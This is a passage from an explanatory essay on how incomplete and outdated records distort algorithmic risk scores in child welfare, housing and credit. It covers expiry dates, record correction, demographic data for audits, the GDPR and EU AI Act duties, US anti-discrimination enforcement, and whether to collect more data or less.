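### Expiry dates for old entries

Expiry dates remove stale entries. US credit bureaus must delete most negative entries after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. The ACLU's audit suggests that a child welfare tool could drop its "ever-in" flags with little loss of accuracy, but that this would do little to narrow the racial gap. The auditors removed the flags altogether and did not test a time limit, which would keep recent jail stays and might preserve more accuracy.

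An expired entry should become "unknown", not "no". Dana's unemployment entry is two years old and out of date, but that does not prove she has a job.

Agencies can also hide an old entry from the model without destroying it. Deletion protects people better, because nobody can later misuse the entry, but it also removes evidence. Allegheny County had expunged abuse referrals from before 2015, which weakened the test of whether its screening tool had reduced racial gaps in removals.

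Models, like entries in a record, need an expiry date, because a promise to update a model has little force if the old version stays in use when the promise is broken. Allegheny County agreed to rebuild its housing model after a year, did so once, and then used the rebuilt model for almost five years.

### Who corrects their own record

Rights to access and correct records can help fix false entries, wrong links and some omissions, but they depend on people knowing that a file exists, understanding it and having a reason to change it. People have little reason to correct mistakes that benefit them. Dana would want to add her nine days in hospital to a housing application, but she would be unlikely to report them to a child welfare hotline. Correction therefore tends to raise scores that are too low when a high score brings help, and to lower scores that are too high when a high score brings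 scrutiny, but it does little about errors in the other direction.

Uneven use of correction procedures can create a gap in record errors between groups where none existed. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a false jail entry. If 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second get theirs removed, 60 false entries remain in the first group and 90 in the second.

The evidence on who uses rights to correct records is mixed. The law professors J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of people in Michigan who became eligible to have a conviction set aside had it set aside within five years. That process clears accurate records instead of correcting false ones, but it involves similar paperwork. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in 2021 that credit disputes were more common on the files of people in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods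 than in mostly white ones. These groups may have more errors to dispute, and a dispute does not always lead to a correction. Uneven use is therefore a risk, but people with the least accurate records sometimes do challenge them.

Agencies can correct some errors without waiting for a complaint. Lageson found old arrests in New Jersey that were still marked as pending. The state could search for every case that has been pending for, say, five years and ask the courts what happened. This moves the work from the person to the agency, and it helps people who would never have asked for a correction.

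### Audits without data on race or disability

An agency can compare errors between groups only if it knows who belongs to each group. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why agencies often lack this information. Privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive data, and lawyers advise organisations not to ask for it unless they must. An organisation may also be easier to sue if it discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it than if it never checked.

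They compare three ways of getting the data:

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose their own category | Often sparse, because many decline | Probably the best | The organisation has to explain its purpose and win trust |
| Staff or paid labellers decide | More complete | Much lower | Expensive for large datasets, and people have no say |
| Software infers it from other data | Nearly complete | Lowest if used alone | People may not know, and the errors can bias the audit |

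US court records show how inaccurate the second method can be. They usually contain the arresting officer's impression of a defendant's race or ethnicity, and they put most Hispanic defendants in another group. Disability is even harder to identify, since many disabilities are invisible and a medical file lists only those that a doctor recorded. An audit that relies on the file would miss disabled people whose records are incomplete.

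Collecting the data also creates risks. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that others can use it to discriminate, and that US authorities can use immigration status to detain and deport people. Even if nobody records that status, country of birth and language can help reveal it. The categories may also fit people badly, and organisations may use the data in ways that nobody agreed to. Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that a search for fairness can become a reason to expand surveillance of whole communities.

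These are good reasons to collect less data and protect it better, but not to stop auditing. Andrus and Villeneuve note that when US states and localities left race out of their COVID-19 data, the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people stayed largely hidden. An agency can ask a sample of people for sensitive information instead of asking everyone, and keep the answers from caseworkers. It can also start with less sensitive characteristics. In Dana's county, the biggest gaps are by insurance and length of residence, which an auditor can examine without asking anyone's race.

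### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. A wrong diagnosis code that is harmless on a bill may be harmful in a risk score, so an agency that reuses billing data to assess risk arguably has to check them again. People can also ask to see their data and to have mistakes corrected and incomplete data completed. A separate directive sets similar rules for police and criminal justice.

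But this principle applies to each person's data separately. Every entry in Dana's file could be correct even if her hospital stay is missing, and Luis has no file to correct. The GDPR does not require an agency to compare how complete its records are for different groups.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for predicting reoffending, judging creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training and testing these systems must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also suit the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers have to:

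- document where the data came from and why someone originally collected them,
- state what they assume the data measure, which bears directly on proxy outcomes such as arrests,
- look for biases and take steps against them, and
- identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

The completeness check described above would be a natural way to meet the last of these duties.

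The law is weaker on the files that software uses to score someone. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. The article does not mention completeness, and it is hard to say what "representative" means for a single person's file. Yet Akpinar and colleagues showed that false zeros cause error during scoring as well as in training.

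None of these AI Act duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model exempt by not significantly changing its design. A city may have a reason to delay a needed rebuild of an outdated model if regulators treat the rebuild as a significant change.

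Developers also lack detailed guidance on how complete the records must be. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The 2026 amendment makes audits easier by letting developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough. The European Union permits organisations that only use a high-risk system to process sensitive data for this purpose, but does not require them to. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and may not give other parties access. These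 conditions address some of Andrus and Villeneuve's worries, but they could make it hard to repeat an audit a few years later or to let outside researchers check it.

### The Dutch dispute over what counts as AI

The AI Act covers a scoring tool only if it is an "AI system", and Dutch lawyers disagree about whether simple tools qualify. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce predictions or decisions. The Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec has this ability, because its developers used data on Swedish prisoners to work out how each input relates to reoffending. It decided that STATIC-99R and two other tools for assessing sexual offenders lack this ability, because people devised their scoring rules.

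Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), doubt that the line is so clear. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Its designers chose the inputs and how to combine them, and the software estimated only the weights. A neural network can identify a separate risk group, such as young people with many convictions, without its designers specifying it. On a narrow reading of "infer", OxRec would therefore fall outside the Act.

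However, computer scientists routinely describe methods as simple as OxRec's, such as the one in many spam filters, as machine learning. OxRec is used to predict, as machine learning models mostly are, whereas statisticians mostly use models to explain. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also favour a wide reading. Bijlsma and colleagues find the Inspectorate's reason for treating STATIC-99R differently unconvincing, because that tool rests on statistical research too.

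They leave open whether to read the Act widely or narrowly. A wide reading could bring much of the everyday statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect whether someone goes to prison, a use the Act expressly lists as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. The wide reading makes more sense for the problem of uneven records, because a false zero does the same damage in a simple formula as in a neural network. Some of these tools can be filled in on paper, in which case the Act would not apply under either reading. The data protection rules on accuracy do not depend on which reading the Court adopts.

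### What US law requires

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 10. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies, but not counties such as Allegheny, to keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus and background-check companies to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy" and to investigate disputes. It does not require landlords or lenders to report on-time payments, so a credit file can be nearly empty without breaking the law.

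Anti-discrimination law could fill part of the gap. The federal *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) says that existing laws apply to automated systems, and lists unrepresentative data, historical bias and other dataset errors as possible sources of unlawful discrimination. The Justice Department and other agencies first issued the statement in 2023, and five more departments, including health, housing and education, joined in 2024.

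The statement does not seem to have been formally revoked. The text is still on the Justice Department's website, although the announcement is now in the archive. (Consumer Finance Monitor reports that a different joint statement, on immigration status in credit decisions, was withdrawn.) But the statement created no new rights, so its value depended on enforcement, and much of that enforcement has ended.

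Most harm from uneven records is unintended, so victims would usually have to rely on a claim of disparate impact, which challenges a practice that disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing these claims in August 2026, as other federal agencies had done. The FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had both signed the joint statement.

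The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. The civil rights group National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over this on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. It was the second such suit, according to the title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

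States can set their own rules, but an agency can follow them only if it knows which systems it uses. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that state officials found six high-risk systems in use, a year after reporting none.

### More data or less

If one group's records are fuller than another's, an agency can fill the gaps or stop using the fuller records. The treatment example shows what each choice does when the county can act on 75 of its 200 people. Group A has full records, and half of group B's treatment episodes are missing:

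| | Crises reached, A | Crises reached, B | People flagged without a crisis, A | People flagged without a crisis, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records as they are | 15 of 20 | 7.5 of 20 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Gaps filled | 11.25 of 20 | 11.25 of 20 | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| Treatment records dropped | 7.5 of 20 | 7.5 of 20 | 30 | 30 |

Filling the gaps and dropping the field both treat the groups equally. Filling the gaps keeps the number of crises reached at 22.5, while dropping the field cuts it to 15, because the county is then choosing at random. If flagged people get housing, filling the gaps is better. If they face an investigation, filling the gaps raises the number of needless investigations in group B from 17.5 to 26.25, and people in that group might reasonably object to handing over their medical history for this purpose.

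Supporters of more data can point to the gains that Zink and colleagues got from patients' own reports and that Reich got from extra survey answers. They also object that removing data can backfire, as it did for Black families when Akpinar and colleagues took the behavioural health fields out of the county birth model.

Advocates of less data reply that new records get put to new uses, as when fraud investigators used the Dutch benefit advisers' notes. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that more data is not always the answer and can itself harm marginalised people. An extra input can also make predictions worse when the recorded outcome is biased, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved, so filling gaps in arrest histories will not help much if arrests are also the outcome.

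People disagree partly because they have different uses of the scores in mind. When a high score leads to help, an agency can ask for more data, because people can choose what to share. When it leads to scrutiny, the agency should have to justify each input and drop weak ones first, such as a decades-old night in jail. But in child welfare, some children in danger live in families with few records, and a tool that uses less data will not find them.

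### When records are too poor to use

Some agencies doubt that their data are good enough for any model. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* describes a federal meeting that 21 state and local child welfare agencies attended. Only four of the states represented had counties that used predictive risk models. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, said that states hesitate to use them because they fear their data are poor.

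Dalton thinks that sharing data between agencies matters more than how clean the data are. She accepts that her county's data contain biases, but says the tools still help staff make less biased decisions than they would by instinct. Racial gaps in Allegheny's investigations narrowed after the tool arrived, which gives her some support. The economist Jason Baron told StateScoop that in another Pennsylvania trial, families whose caseworkers had a model's help were reported again less often. But Dalton also describes her county's linked data as among the best in the country, so the county's results may not carry over to one where half of the systems cannot exchange files.

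Alex Adams, the federal official in charge of child welfare, complained that national data on the system are about two years out of date. He wants states to report fewer data points, but ones that reveal more about children's safety. Hotline screeners may see much newer records than those states send to the federal government, but a model trained on the national data would be about two years out of date from the start.

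Refusing to use a model has drawbacks too, because staff still have to decide, often from the same records. Before Allegheny had its tools, its screeners investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score, and its housing interview was little better than chance. An agency can also decline to use a model in individual cases, as Allegheny does when it has almost no information about a family.

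The argument against deploying a model is strongest when a high score brings a penalty and the agency has no outside source to check the scores against, because it then cannot tell whose scores are wrong or whether they are too high or too low. The agency could run the model for a year without showing staff the scores, then compare the scores with what happened. But if it takes those outcomes from its own files, the test will leave out people who are missing from them.
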